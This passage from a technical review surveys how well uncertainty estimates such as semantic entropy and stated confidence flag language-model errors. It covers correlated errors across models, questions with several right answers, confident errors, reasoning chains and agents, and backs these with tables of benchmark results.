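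The pattern persists in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of independent votes. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth

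k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. Nine models from seven families had a correlation of 0.39 on sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, which makes them worth 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of additional models could raise the figure above 2.6. People disagree about many of these pairs, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings, but a test on choosing the better of two replies gave a similar result, 2.0.

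Correlated votes can still help identify doubtful answers. The majority vote was hardly more accurate than the best single model, but it was right 91% of the time when all nine models agreed and only about 63% of the time on the remaining pairs. If the nine votes had been independent, unanimous agreement would have justified 99.99% confidence rather than 91%.

What no such method can detect is a question on which every model gives the same wrong answer. Liu derives how often this should happen from the models' average accuracy a, their error correlation ρ, and the chance s that a wrong model gives the most tempting wrong answer. For M models it is

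s^M × Π ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), with k = 1/ρ − 1 and j running from 0 to M − 1.

If four models are each right 80% of the time and s = 0.5, they all agree on a wrong answer about once in 10,000 questions when their errors are independent, and 44 times when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. In Liu's measurements, the share was zero on AIME, 3% on GPQA and 14% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. Models are less likely to agree on a wrong answer when they must produce a number, as on AIME, than when they choose from a list of options.

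Pairwise correlations may also understate the problem in large groups. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on 5.2% of 330 problems from the mathematics test MATH-500, about 2.5 times the rate their correlations predicted. That is only 17 problems, and faulty grading may explain some of them. By Liu's grading, Qwen3-235B solved all but 7 of the test's 500 problems at least once in twelve attempts, so a single model should have been able to solve at least ten of Chen's 17. If the answer key is wrong, every model that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. This could account for part of the rise in shared errors among accurate models, since they make fewer real errors.

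A pattern of shared successes and failures also doesn't prove that models lack the same knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of MMLU questions that 24 small models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from general ability, the strongest pattern depended on the letter of the right option. It came largely from one model, Llama 3.2 1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. Little of the pattern remained when Ali rotated the options and counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in every position. However, agreement with two larger models still flagged Qwen2.5-7B's errors better than 100 of its own samples did.

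## How the estimates fare against each source of uncertainty

Most tests of uncertainty estimates use questions with one right answer. Goloburda and colleagues tested 16 estimates on their 539 triplets of single-answer, several-answer and vague questions. Averaged over five models, every estimate did best on the single-answer questions.

### The triplet experiment

The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, and GPT-5 graded their answers. If a question had several right answers, any of them counted as right. If a question was vague, only asking for clarification or refusing to answer counted as right. Three models never did either, and the other two did so at most 3.5% of the time, so nearly all answers to vague questions counted as errors.

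The vague questions have hardly any right answers, so they can't show how well an estimate ranks right answers above wrong ones. Goloburda and colleagues therefore mixed them with the single-answer questions. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio (PRR, where 0 is random and 1 is ideal) for ten of the estimates.

| Estimate | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus vague questions | All three kinds |
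|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Perplexity | 0.556 | 0.372 | 0.415 | 0.372 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 | 0.401 |
| Monte Carlo sequence entropy | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Number of meanings | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.308 |
| Degree matrix | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
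| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| CoCoA with mean token entropy | 0.605 | 0.413 | 0.453 | 0.400 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Semantic density did best on single-answer questions, but its score fell from 0.644 to 0.392 when several answers were right. Stated confidence fell the most, from 0.611 to 0.262. On the full mixture of questions, Monte Carlo sequence entropy did best. It averages −log p over sampled answers without comparing their meanings. It beat semantic entropy by only 0.001, so the more elaborate methods lost their advantage, but no simple method was clearly better.

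### Too high for several answers, too low for vague questions

When a question has several right answers, a model that has learned them spreads its probability over them. The uncertainty estimates then rise, so right answers score about the same as wrong ones.

When a question is vague, the model tends to settle on one reading, such as the English Civil War for "that war", so its sampled answers agree and the uncertainty estimates stay low. Gemma 3 12B's answers to vague questions looked less uncertain than its wrong answers to clear ones.

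Moving the threshold for rejecting answers can't correct both errors. A looser threshold accepts more right answers to "Name one of the two main factions", but also more answers about "that war", and a stricter one rejects more of both.

The prompt may partly explain why the models tended not to ask for clarification. It required one short sentence containing only the answer, which discourages questions. The prompt is a weaker explanation for the low estimates, because a model that was uncertain which of two wars was meant could still have named different sides in different samples.

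### Differences between models

The averages obscure large differences. The table compares the PRR of semantic entropy and stated confidence. Each cell lists results for questions with one right answer, questions with several, and a mix of single-answer and vague questions, in that order.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.611 / 0.640 / 0.530 | 0.427 / 0.201 / 0.333 |
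| Gemma 3 12B | 0.605 / 0.484 / 0.434 | 0.437 / 0.338 / 0.415 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.533 / 0.530 / 0.392 | 0.572 / 0.400 / 0.528 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.743 / 0.237 / 0.478 | 0.764 / 0.076 / 0.530 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.454 / 0.252 / 0.389 | 0.855 / 0.295 / 0.305 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, 4 of the 16 estimates did slightly better on questions with several right answers than on questions with one, and for Qwen2.5 14B, 7 did. Goloburda and colleagues suggest that a small model may have learned only one of the right answers and repeat it, which keeps its probabilities concentrated. For Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, having several right answers hurt all 16 estimates more than adding vague questions did. If their explanation is right, having several right answers will hurt the estimates more as models learn more.

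When vague questions were included, stated confidence was the best of all 16 estimates for Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.3 70B, so some models' stated confidence seems to reflect vagueness in the question. GPT-4.1's showed little sign of this. Its score of 0.855 on single-answer questions is also less reliable than it looks, because the model got only 28 of the 539 wrong.

Goloburda and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, which reason before answering. These services don't provide token probabilities, so they tested only stated confidence and four estimates that compare sampled answers. All five again did best on questions with one right answer. For GPT-5.4, eccentricity, which measures how widely the sampled answers scatter, scored 0.745 on those questions and 0.392 on questions with several right answers. For GPT-5.6, counting the distinct meanings scored −0.029 on questions with several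 right answers, slightly worse than dropping answers at random.

Stated confidence did better than the other four estimates on the full mixture. It scored 0.542 for GPT-5.4, where none of the others exceeded 0.385, and 0.422 for GPT-5.6, where none exceeded 0.277. On average over the five older models, it had ranked second to last of the 16 estimates.

### Why entropy works when one answer is right

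Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain this pattern mathematically. Let p be the model's distribution over the meanings of its answers and p* the right distribution. They split the model's expected log loss into two parts:

−Σ p* log p = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p).

The entropy H(p*) is the aleatoric uncertainty, and the divergence KL(p*‖p) is the epistemic uncertainty.

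If only one answer is right, H(p*) is zero and the epistemic uncertainty is −log p(right answer). High entropy then guarantees high epistemic uncertainty, because a spread-out distribution can't give much probability to any answer, including the right one. For example, if there are two possible answers and the entropy is at least 0.72 bits, neither answer can have a probability above 0.8, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least −log₂ 0.8, or 0.32 bits.

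Low entropy gives no such guarantee, since the model may be confidently wrong. But confident errors must be rare if the model does well on average. When the entropy is at most 0.47 bits, the top answer has a probability of at least 0.9. The epistemic uncertainty is then at most 0.15 bits if that answer is right, and at least 3.3 bits if it is wrong, because the right answer has a probability of at most 0.1.

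Suppose the model's average loss is 0.3 bits and 60% of its answers have low entropy. If a share w of those are confident errors, they alone contribute at least 0.6 × w × 3.3 bits to the average, so w can't exceed about 0.15. In general,

P(low epistemic uncertainty | low entropy) ≥ 1 − L / (−log(1 − γ) × P(low entropy)),

where L is the average loss and γ is the smallest probability that the top answer can have at that entropy. The bound limits how many confident errors there can be, but it doesn't help to find them.

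### Why it stops working when several are right

Neither result holds once several answers can be right. The table compares two models that each divide their probability between two answers.

| Model's probabilities | Entropy | Epistemic uncertainty if only the first answer is right | Epistemic uncertainty if both are equally right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.29 bits | 0.07 bits | 1.20 bits |

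The model with the higher entropy has the higher epistemic uncertainty if only one of the two answers is right, but the lower epistemic uncertainty if both are equally right.

Tomov and colleagues prove that no function of p alone can avoid this problem. For any p, the right distribution might be p itself, which makes the epistemic uncertainty zero. It might instead put all the probability on the answer that is least likely under p, which makes the epistemic uncertainty at least log K, where K is the number of possible answers. Any score computed from p has the same value in both cases.

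Ensembles have the same weakness. If one model always names the Royalists and another always names the Parliamentarians, their mutual information is as high as possible, even though their average, 0.5 for each name, is exactly right when both answers are equally good.

The proof doesn't rule out methods that use other information, such as the wording of the question, the hidden state, or the model's response to a changed prompt. It also allows entropy to work when a developer knows that every question has one right answer.

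### Measuring against Wikipedia

To test this on real models, Tomov and colleagues needed a correct distribution for every question, which they derived from how often each fact appears in English Wikipedia. They had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite questions from MAQA and AmbigQA to ask for one answer, then searched for passages containing both a keyword from the question and a correct answer. Another model checked that each passage states the fact. For a question that asks for one component of the fire triangle, 31 passages support heat, 32 support fuel and 25 support oxygen, so the correct distribution is about 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. This process produced 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA.

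The table gives the probability that an estimate correctly ranks two questions by their epistemic uncertainty, which can be interpreted like an AUROC. TriviaQA represents questions with one right answer.

| Estimate | TriviaQA | MAQA version | AmbigQA version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy, Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Small neural network on the hidden state, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
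| Small neural network on the hidden state, Gemma 3 12B | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Mutual information between three models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

The gap was wider for larger models. Semantic entropy's score on TriviaQA improved from 0.78 with the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 0.93 with the largest (27 billion), but its score on the MAQA version fell from 0.69 to 0.52.

These results depend on the assumption that a model should match Wikipedia's frequencies. Tomov and colleagues repeated the count with two other text collections, and the scores barely changed. They also found that models do better on questions whose facts appear more often. These findings show that the counts are stable and related to what models learn, but not that they are the right target. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that a language model would approach this distribution even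 with unlimited data.

The fire triangle shows why the target matters. A model that always answers "heat" is always right, but its epistemic uncertainty is about 2.7 bits if answers missing from the samples are given a probability of 0.01, as Tomov and colleagues do. A model that is wrong half the time and otherwise names heat, fuel and oxygen in Wikipedia's proportions has an epistemic uncertainty of only 1 bit. This measure therefore rates the model that is always right as more uncertain, which is the opposite of what a user who wants one correct answer needs.

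The standard makes more sense when the proportions matter. Tomov and colleagues give the example of a question about which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, where several drugs are plausible but not equally likely. Even there, Wikipedia shows how often people write about a drug, which is different from how often it suits a patient.

The decline is smaller for small models when answers are marked simply as right or wrong. In Goloburda and colleagues' experiment, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.81 for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, whether questions had one right answer or several. Tomov and colleagues report 0.54 for the same model, although both sets of questions come from MAQA. For larger models, AUROC falls on questions with several right answers even under right-or-wrong marking, from 0.85 to 0.65 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.73 to 0.62 for GPT-4.1. Having several right answers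 therefore weakens the estimates for models that know those answers, but the nearly random scores partly reflect the Wikipedia standard.

### Confident errors

Confident errors can occur even when only one answer is right. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) looked for them on questions that the model can answer correctly, to see whether they occur only where the model learned something false.

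They asked each question six times and counted the answer as known if all six replies were right. They then asked the question again with a different, ordinary prompt, such as one that told the model to be accurate. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the new prompts led to errors on 3% to 14% of the known questions. Mistral 7B, for instance, had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean but placed it in the Pacific when told to keep its replies grounded in facts.

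To check that the model really had the knowledge, they added to its hidden states a vector that pushed it towards true answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only about 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the model had failed every time.

Simhi and colleagues then measured certainty with token probabilities and semantic entropy, and set the threshold where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on questions a model could otherwise answer correctly had certainty above this threshold. For Mistral 7B, these confident errors made up roughly 1% of a set of questions people had typed into Google. The model could answer 31% of the questions correctly, erred on about 9% of those under realistic prompts, and had a token probability above the threshold in about 40% of these errors. The 1% excludes confident errors on questions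 the model could not answer correctly, which Simhi and colleagues did not count.

The confident errors recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict, so they were not just measurement noise. When certainty was measured by semantic entropy, the sets of confident errors from two different prompts overlapped by 13% to 27%, compared with 4% to 10% for random sets of errors of the same size. Pairs of models, however, shared few of the errors they made despite knowing the answer, so comparing models might expose some of these errors.

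Methods that withhold uncertain answers caught a far smaller share of confident errors than of errors in general, partly because the test selected errors the model was certain about. A probe on the model's hidden state did better, and improved further when confident errors made up 65% of its training examples.

### Is it all clustering?

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that confident errors reveal a basic flaw in the mainstream estimates. They say these estimates are only forms of unsupervised clustering, which sorts items into groups without knowing what the groups should be. Clustering shows whether answers agree, but not whether they are true. Semantic entropy groups answers explicitly, while the methods that build a graph of similarities count its groups indirectly. Chen and colleagues extend the argument to P(True) because hidden states with high and low P(True) form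 separate groups in a plot.

They also found that the estimates disagree about which answers are doubtful. On school science questions answered by Qwen2.5-32B, they listed the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain. The lists from semantic entropy and P(True) had an overlap of 0.08, measured as shared questions divided by all questions on either list. Two random lists would have an overlap of about 0.05.

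The argument is strongest against methods that compare samples. It is weaker against P(True), because a classifier trained to recognise true answers could also produce two separate groups of hidden states, and Chen and colleagues recommend such classifiers. They exempt token probabilities and ensembles from the criticism, but dismiss token probabilities as poor on free-form answers. Perplexity, which is computed from token probabilities, has since beaten semantic entropy in several comparisons.

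Defenders of the mainstream methods can reply that agreement between samples is useful evidence, though not proof. Comparing samples catches errors that vary from run to run, and Tomov and colleagues' bounds explain why this works for questions with one right answer. Sebastian Farquhar, who helped develop semantic entropy, acknowledged its limit in the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won’t catch that."

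Chen and colleagues answer that easy cases dominate averages such as AUROC and hide the failures that matter most. They propose measuring how many errors a method catches while raising false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of right answers. But this measure would reward methods for flagging the most obviously uncertain errors. Counting the errors that remain among the most confident answers would test their concern more directly.

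### Iterative prompting

Yadkori and colleagues proposed a method in 2024 to separate a lack of knowledge from a choice between several right answers. The program puts a possible answer into the prompt and asks the question again. The idea is that a model that knows the right answers will ignore the suggestion, while one that is guessing will follow it. The score is the mutual information between the successive answers y₁ and y₂:

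I = Σ p(y₁, y₂) log [p(y₁, y₂) / (p(y₁) p(y₂))].

Suppose a model names each of the two English Civil War factions half the time, whichever one the prompt suggests. The entropy of its answers is 1 bit, but the mutual information between the suggested name and the answer is zero. A second model doesn't know which side fought for King Charles. It also gives each name half the time at first, but when the prompt suggests a name, it repeats that name 90% of the time. Its mutual information is 0.53 bits.

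The assumption can fail in either direction. A model that can name both factions, the Royalists and the Parliamentarians, may answer with whichever one the prompt has not suggested. The mutual information is then 1 bit, although every answer is right. A model that assigns a very high probability to a false answer may give that answer whatever the prompt suggests, and the mutual information is then zero.

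In Tomov and colleagues' tests with Llama 3.1 8B, iterative prompting scored 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.53 on the MAQA version, about the same as semantic entropy. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) found iterative prompting much worse than the alternatives. With Qwen3-14B, its PRR was 0.204 on TriviaQA and 0.014 on AmbigQA, compared with 0.641 and 0.421 for semantic entropy.

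### Predicting ambiguity separately

Staliūnaitė and colleagues instead train a classifier to estimate the probability a that a question is ambiguous. Two small networks then predict whether the answer is wrong, one specialised in clear questions and the other in ambiguous ones. The final prediction is a weighted average,

(1 − a) × prediction for clear questions + a × prediction for ambiguous questions.

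The table gives the PRR for Qwen3-14B. The baseline is a single network that uses the same uncertainty estimates without any information about ambiguity.

| Dataset and estimates used | Baseline | With predicted ambiguity | With ambiguity labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA, six estimates together | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
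| TriviaQA, iterative prompting | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |
| TriviaQA, six estimates together | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

The predicted probabilities often helped more than the labels, even though the classifier was far from accurate. Its AUROC for recognising ambiguous questions was 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues think a probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label, but that can hardly explain the result for iterative prompting on TriviaQA, where the labels gave no benefit and the predicted probabilities nearly tripled the score.

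More likely, the classifier's output also contains information about errors, because its inputs include features of the sampled answers and the hidden states. The TriviaQA labels came from a language model, so mistakes in them may account for some of the difference. Adding predicted ambiguity to a baseline that already used all six estimates gained only 0.01 to 0.02. A variant that adjusts the error score in proportion to the ambiguity gained 0.03 on TriviaQA. Even these gains may be overstated, because the researchers chose the networks' settings on the same questions.

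How a system should use the prediction depends on what counts as a good reply. When asked how many levels Pac-Man has, a model may answer 256, the total, or 21, the number before the difficulty levels off. Staliūnaitė and colleagues accept both answers, and their method lowers the predicted chance of error from 74% to nearly zero. Under Goloburda and colleagues' scoring of vague questions, either number would be wrong because the correct reply is a clarifying question.

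### Training on several answers per question

Tomov and colleagues conclude that developers should build uncertainty into training instead of extracting it afterwards. They point to work by Ahdritz and colleagues (2024) on higher-order calibration, which uses several independent answers to each training question.

Pairs of answers contain information that single answers don't. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to each of two answers on many questions. If both answers are right on every question, and people name them equally often, two people will agree half the time. If only one answer is right on each question and people know it, they will always agree. Single answers look the same in both cases, but a model that learns to predict pairs can distinguish the two cases. Coin tosses show the same difference. Two tosses of a fair coin match half the time, while two tosses of the coin of unknown bias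 match two thirds of the time.

A model trained this way predicts a range of possible answer distributions for each question. It is calibrated in the higher-order sense if, among questions that get the same prediction, the true distributions vary as much as the model predicted. The total entropy then splits into aleatoric and epistemic parts, as it does for an ensemble. Suitable training data is hard to find because ordinary text rarely contains several independent answers to the same question. Tomov and colleagues did not test the approach on their datasets.

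Spectrum tuning, a simpler form of training, teaches a model to keep a range of valid answers without training it to report its uncertainty. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested two models tuned this way. The models' errors were only marginally easier to predict than those of the ordinary versions, and information about ambiguity still helped predict them.

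## Long answers, reasoning chains and agents

A biography, a calculation or a bug fix contains many claims or steps, and one confidence score for the whole can't show which ones are wrong. Such a score is also ambiguous, because it could mean the expected share of claims that are right or the chance that all of them are. If a text makes ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the first figure is 95% and the second is about 60%.

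### Scoring a long text claim by claim

Farquhar and colleagues' biography experiment split each text into claims and tested them one at a time. Later methods also split the text, score the pieces and combine the scores, but try to do so with less computation. Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AGSC*, use four steps:

1. The model answers the same prompt five times. The program scores the first answer and uses the other four as references.
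2. A natural language inference (NLI) model compares each sentence of the first answer with each reference. If it gives entailment a probability e and contradiction c, the support is e / (e + c). The sentence's uncertainty is one minus its average support.
3. If the NLI model's most likely label is "neutral", the program checks whether e and c differ by more than 0.1 on average. If they do, it splits the sentence into single facts and scores those. If not, it skips the sentence as irrelevant.
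4. The program groups the scored pieces by theme, averages the uncertainty within each theme, and weights each theme by its share of the text.

If the four references support a sentence about Thomas Fairfax by 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, its uncertainty is 0.3.

Luo and colleagues tested this on 500 biographies and 380 answers about 38 mixed topics. The table gives the correlation between uncertainty and an automatic measure of factual accuracy, where −1 would be ideal.

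| Model and texts | Shared words | Splitting every sentence | AGSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, biographies | −0.438 | −0.572 | −0.708 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, biographies | −0.262 | −0.517 | −0.645 |
| Llama 3 70B, biographies | −0.258 | −0.239 | −0.339 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, mixed topics | −0.163 | −0.327 | −0.370 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, mixed topics | −0.140 | −0.255 | −0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B, mixed topics | −0.034 | −0.128 | −0.175 |

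AGSC also took about 60% less time than splitting every sentence. A correlation of −0.708 accounts for half of the variation in accuracy between texts, compared with 14% for a correlation of −0.370.

The role of the themes is puzzling. Let U(h) be the uncertainty of piece h, γₕₖ the share of that piece assigned to theme k, and Mₖ the sum of those shares over all N pieces. The published formula for the whole text is then

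Σₖ (Mₖ / N) × (1 / Mₖ) Σₕ γₕₖ U(h) = (1 / N) Σₕ U(h),

because each piece's shares add up to one. The themes cancel, leaving a plain average. Yet Luo and colleagues report that removing the themes weakened the correlation on mixed topics from −0.370 to −0.204. Their program must differ from the formula in some way, so the source of that gain is unclear.

Splitting an answer into separate facts can introduce errors. "Fairfax refused to lead the invasion of Scotland, so Cromwell took over" might become two facts, one of which is "Cromwell took over". An NLI model given only that fact could match it to a passage about Cromwell taking over the government. Mathematics and code are even harder to split, because whether a line is correct may depend on the lines before it.

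Skipping is also risky because if a model invents a detail in one answer and the other four don't mention it, the program may discard the detail as irrelevant. Even so, removing the adaptive step weakened the correlation on biographies from −0.708 to −0.512, so the step seems to help on average. An error that appears in all five answers gets a low uncertainty, as with any method that compares samples.

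### How small doubts add up

In a chain of reasoning, one wrong step can spoil the result. The earlier example of a 20-step calculation, with a 98% chance of getting each step right, succeeds only 67% of the time if the steps are independent, but they rarely are. Suppose a model misreads 2% of problems and gets every step of those wrong, but makes no other mistakes. Then each step is right 98% of the time, and so is the whole chain. At the other extreme, if no chain contains more than one error, 20 × 2% = 40% of chains contain one, and only 60% are fully right. A model can therefore be perfectly calibrated at every step and get anywhere from 60% to 98% of whole chains right.

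Later steps can also correct earlier errors. If the model corrects nine in ten of its independent errors, the chance of an uncorrected error falls to 0.2% per step, and 96% of chains end up right.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent's confidence can be calibrated at each step but not for the run as a whole. They prove a bound on the error from multiplying the step probabilities together, and the bound depends on how strongly the steps' errors are correlated. They found that these errors were correlated in records of real agent runs.

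### Confidence in single steps

In *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for the step that went wrong by comparing solutions to the same problem. For example, if a problem asks for the size of an army with 8 companies of 100 foot soldiers and 6 troops of 60 cavalry, some solutions compute the 800 foot soldiers first and others the 360 cavalry. Correct solutions will usually contain both numbers, so a step that arrives at 480 cavalry stands out.

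They sampled 20 solutions per problem. The simpler version of their method scores a step by how closely it resembles steps in the correct solutions. The other version represents each solution as a graph of intermediate results and the operations that connect them, and trains a small network to predict which parts correct solutions share. Each table cell lists the AUROC of token entropy first and that of the graph method second.

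| Model | School arithmetic | Questions combining several facts | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 / 0.69 | 0.55 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.52 / 0.73 | 0.61 / 0.81 | 0.52 / 0.58 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.46 / 0.79 | 0.60 / 0.66 | 0.52 / 0.69 |

The graph method had the best AUROC in seven of the nine cases, but it was weak on competition mathematics, where locating an error would be most useful. Its scores are also too poorly calibrated to use as probabilities, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.18 and 0.41. A correct but unusual step will tend to score low because few other solutions contain it.

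Highlighting low-confidence steps helped models correct wrong answers. On questions that combine several facts, it raised the success rate by up to 13.5% compared with only telling the model that its answer was wrong. In practice, it is often unclear which answers are wrong, or which solutions are correct enough to learn from. Liu and colleagues tried treating the most common answer as correct. This made almost no difference for Phi-4-reasoning, but the AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.57 for Llama 3.1 8B, whose most common answers were often wrong.

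### Signs of doubt in the reasoning text

A model's long reasoning often includes "Wait", self-directed questions and fresh starts. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested whether such features indicate uncertainty about medical questions. They counted the tokens, self-directed questions and occurrences of "Wait" in the reasoning. They then trained a simple regression on 40% of the medical questions, with their correct answers, to turn these counts into a confidence score. The table gives results for DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B, in that order.

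| Estimate | Answers needed | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token log probability | One | 0.661 / 0.735 | 0.168 / 0.159 |
| Counts from the reasoning | One | 0.793 / 0.769 | 0.014 / 0.039 |
| Semantic entropy | Ten | 0.837 / 0.861 | 0.051 / 0.065 |

The counts came fairly close to semantic entropy at ranking answers, without needing the extra samples. Their lower ECE is less impressive, because the regression was trained on graded answers to similar questions and semantic entropy was not.

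*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 reasoning texts from 15 models and found that training models to reason makes them voice uncertainty more often. But voiced uncertainty was often unrelated to correctness, or went with wrong answers. The medical regression depends on that link with wrong answers. Where there is no link, counts of voiced uncertainty can't help predict errors, so a developer would have to check for the link on each new model and task.

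The token probabilities of an answer may be less informative after long reasoning. Once a model has written "so it must be the Royalists", the next mention of the Royalists is nearly certain, even if the model was uncertain earlier. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests that the uncertainty is spread over the reasoning. In four of seven tests on reasoning models, stated confidence ranked answers better than a calibrated score based on token probabilities.

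### Whether longer reasoning improves calibration

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with versions that don't reason at length, on six sets of questions. The reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On trivia, the ECE was 0.084 for GLM-4 and 0.029 for its reasoning version, although their accuracy was almost the same (81% and 82%). On another set of factual questions, the reasoning version was less accurate but still better calibrated, so higher accuracy can't explain the whole improvement.

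The best-known result from this study is less reliable. Qwen3-32B's reported ECE is 0.207 without reasoning and 0.063 with it, but the results for Qwen3 with reasoning are identical to those for another model, QwQ, in every column of the main tables. One set was probably copied by mistake. However, Tao and colleagues' comparison of 80 models found a similar improvement for Qwen3-32B.

Yoon and colleagues attribute improved calibration to exploring alternatives and backtracking during reasoning. Calibration improved gradually as the reasoning went on, and got worse when they removed the passages where the model did these things.

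Other experiments found that more reasoning made calibration worse. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models answered wrongly at every reasoning level, and found that deeper reasoning made the models more confident in those wrong answers. Between the low and high settings, ECE rose by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. Looking only at wrong answers exaggerates the harm, since a rise in confidence would improve calibration on questions a model answers correctly but with low confidence.

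Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, also found that larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident. But the models were predicting how confident climate scientists were in statements from official reports, not whether their own answers were right. The best model matched the scientists' label 48.7% of the time without search and 89.3% with search. Part of that gain may come from finding the original sentence, which has the label printed after it.

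These results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish chains that run long without intervention from those lengthened by a user's setting. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that longer chains went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, presumably because models write more on hard questions. This is only weak evidence about what happens when a developer raises the limit on the same question. Extra reasoning can help if it tests an alternative, but it can't supply a missing fact, and it may only add arguments for the first guess.

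Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked two newer models for their confidence before they attempted a problem and again after they had answered it.

| Model and questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic puzzles | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
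| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic puzzles | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

Answering first helped in most cases, but it made Claude's confidence on logic puzzles clearly worse. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence before and after answering also has different targets. If a model solves a problem on 60% of its attempts, its confidence should be 60% before an attempt. Afterwards, it should be near 100% for a good attempt and near zero for a bad one.

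### What changes when a model acts

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. These tools add uncertainty that cannot be measured by inspecting the model. A search may return an outdated page, or a test may pass although the code is wrong. But an agent can reduce its uncertainty while it works by looking something up or asking the user.

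Suppose a user asks who commanded the army in "that war", and the agent gives a 60% chance to the English Civil War and 40% to the American War of Independence. The agent can remove these 0.97 bits of uncertainty by asking which war the user means, but not by consulting an encyclopedia. If the user has named the war and the agent doesn't know the commander, an encyclopedia helps and asking the user probably won't.

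Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, argue that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty breaks down for language model agents. They begin with contradictions that exist even without agents. Researchers dispute whether epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between models, as mutual information assumes, and some measure it by distance from the training data instead. Aleatoric uncertainty, the irreducible kind, has a similar problem. When someone fits a straight line to curved data, the remaining error is irreducible if only straight lines are allowed, but a curve could reduce it.

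In a conversation, the boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty moves. Uncertainty about which war "that war" refers to is epistemic while the agent can still ask, and becomes aleatoric once it decides to stop asking. Because the label depends on whether the agent intends to ask, the agent can't use it to decide whether to ask.

They propose three directions for research:

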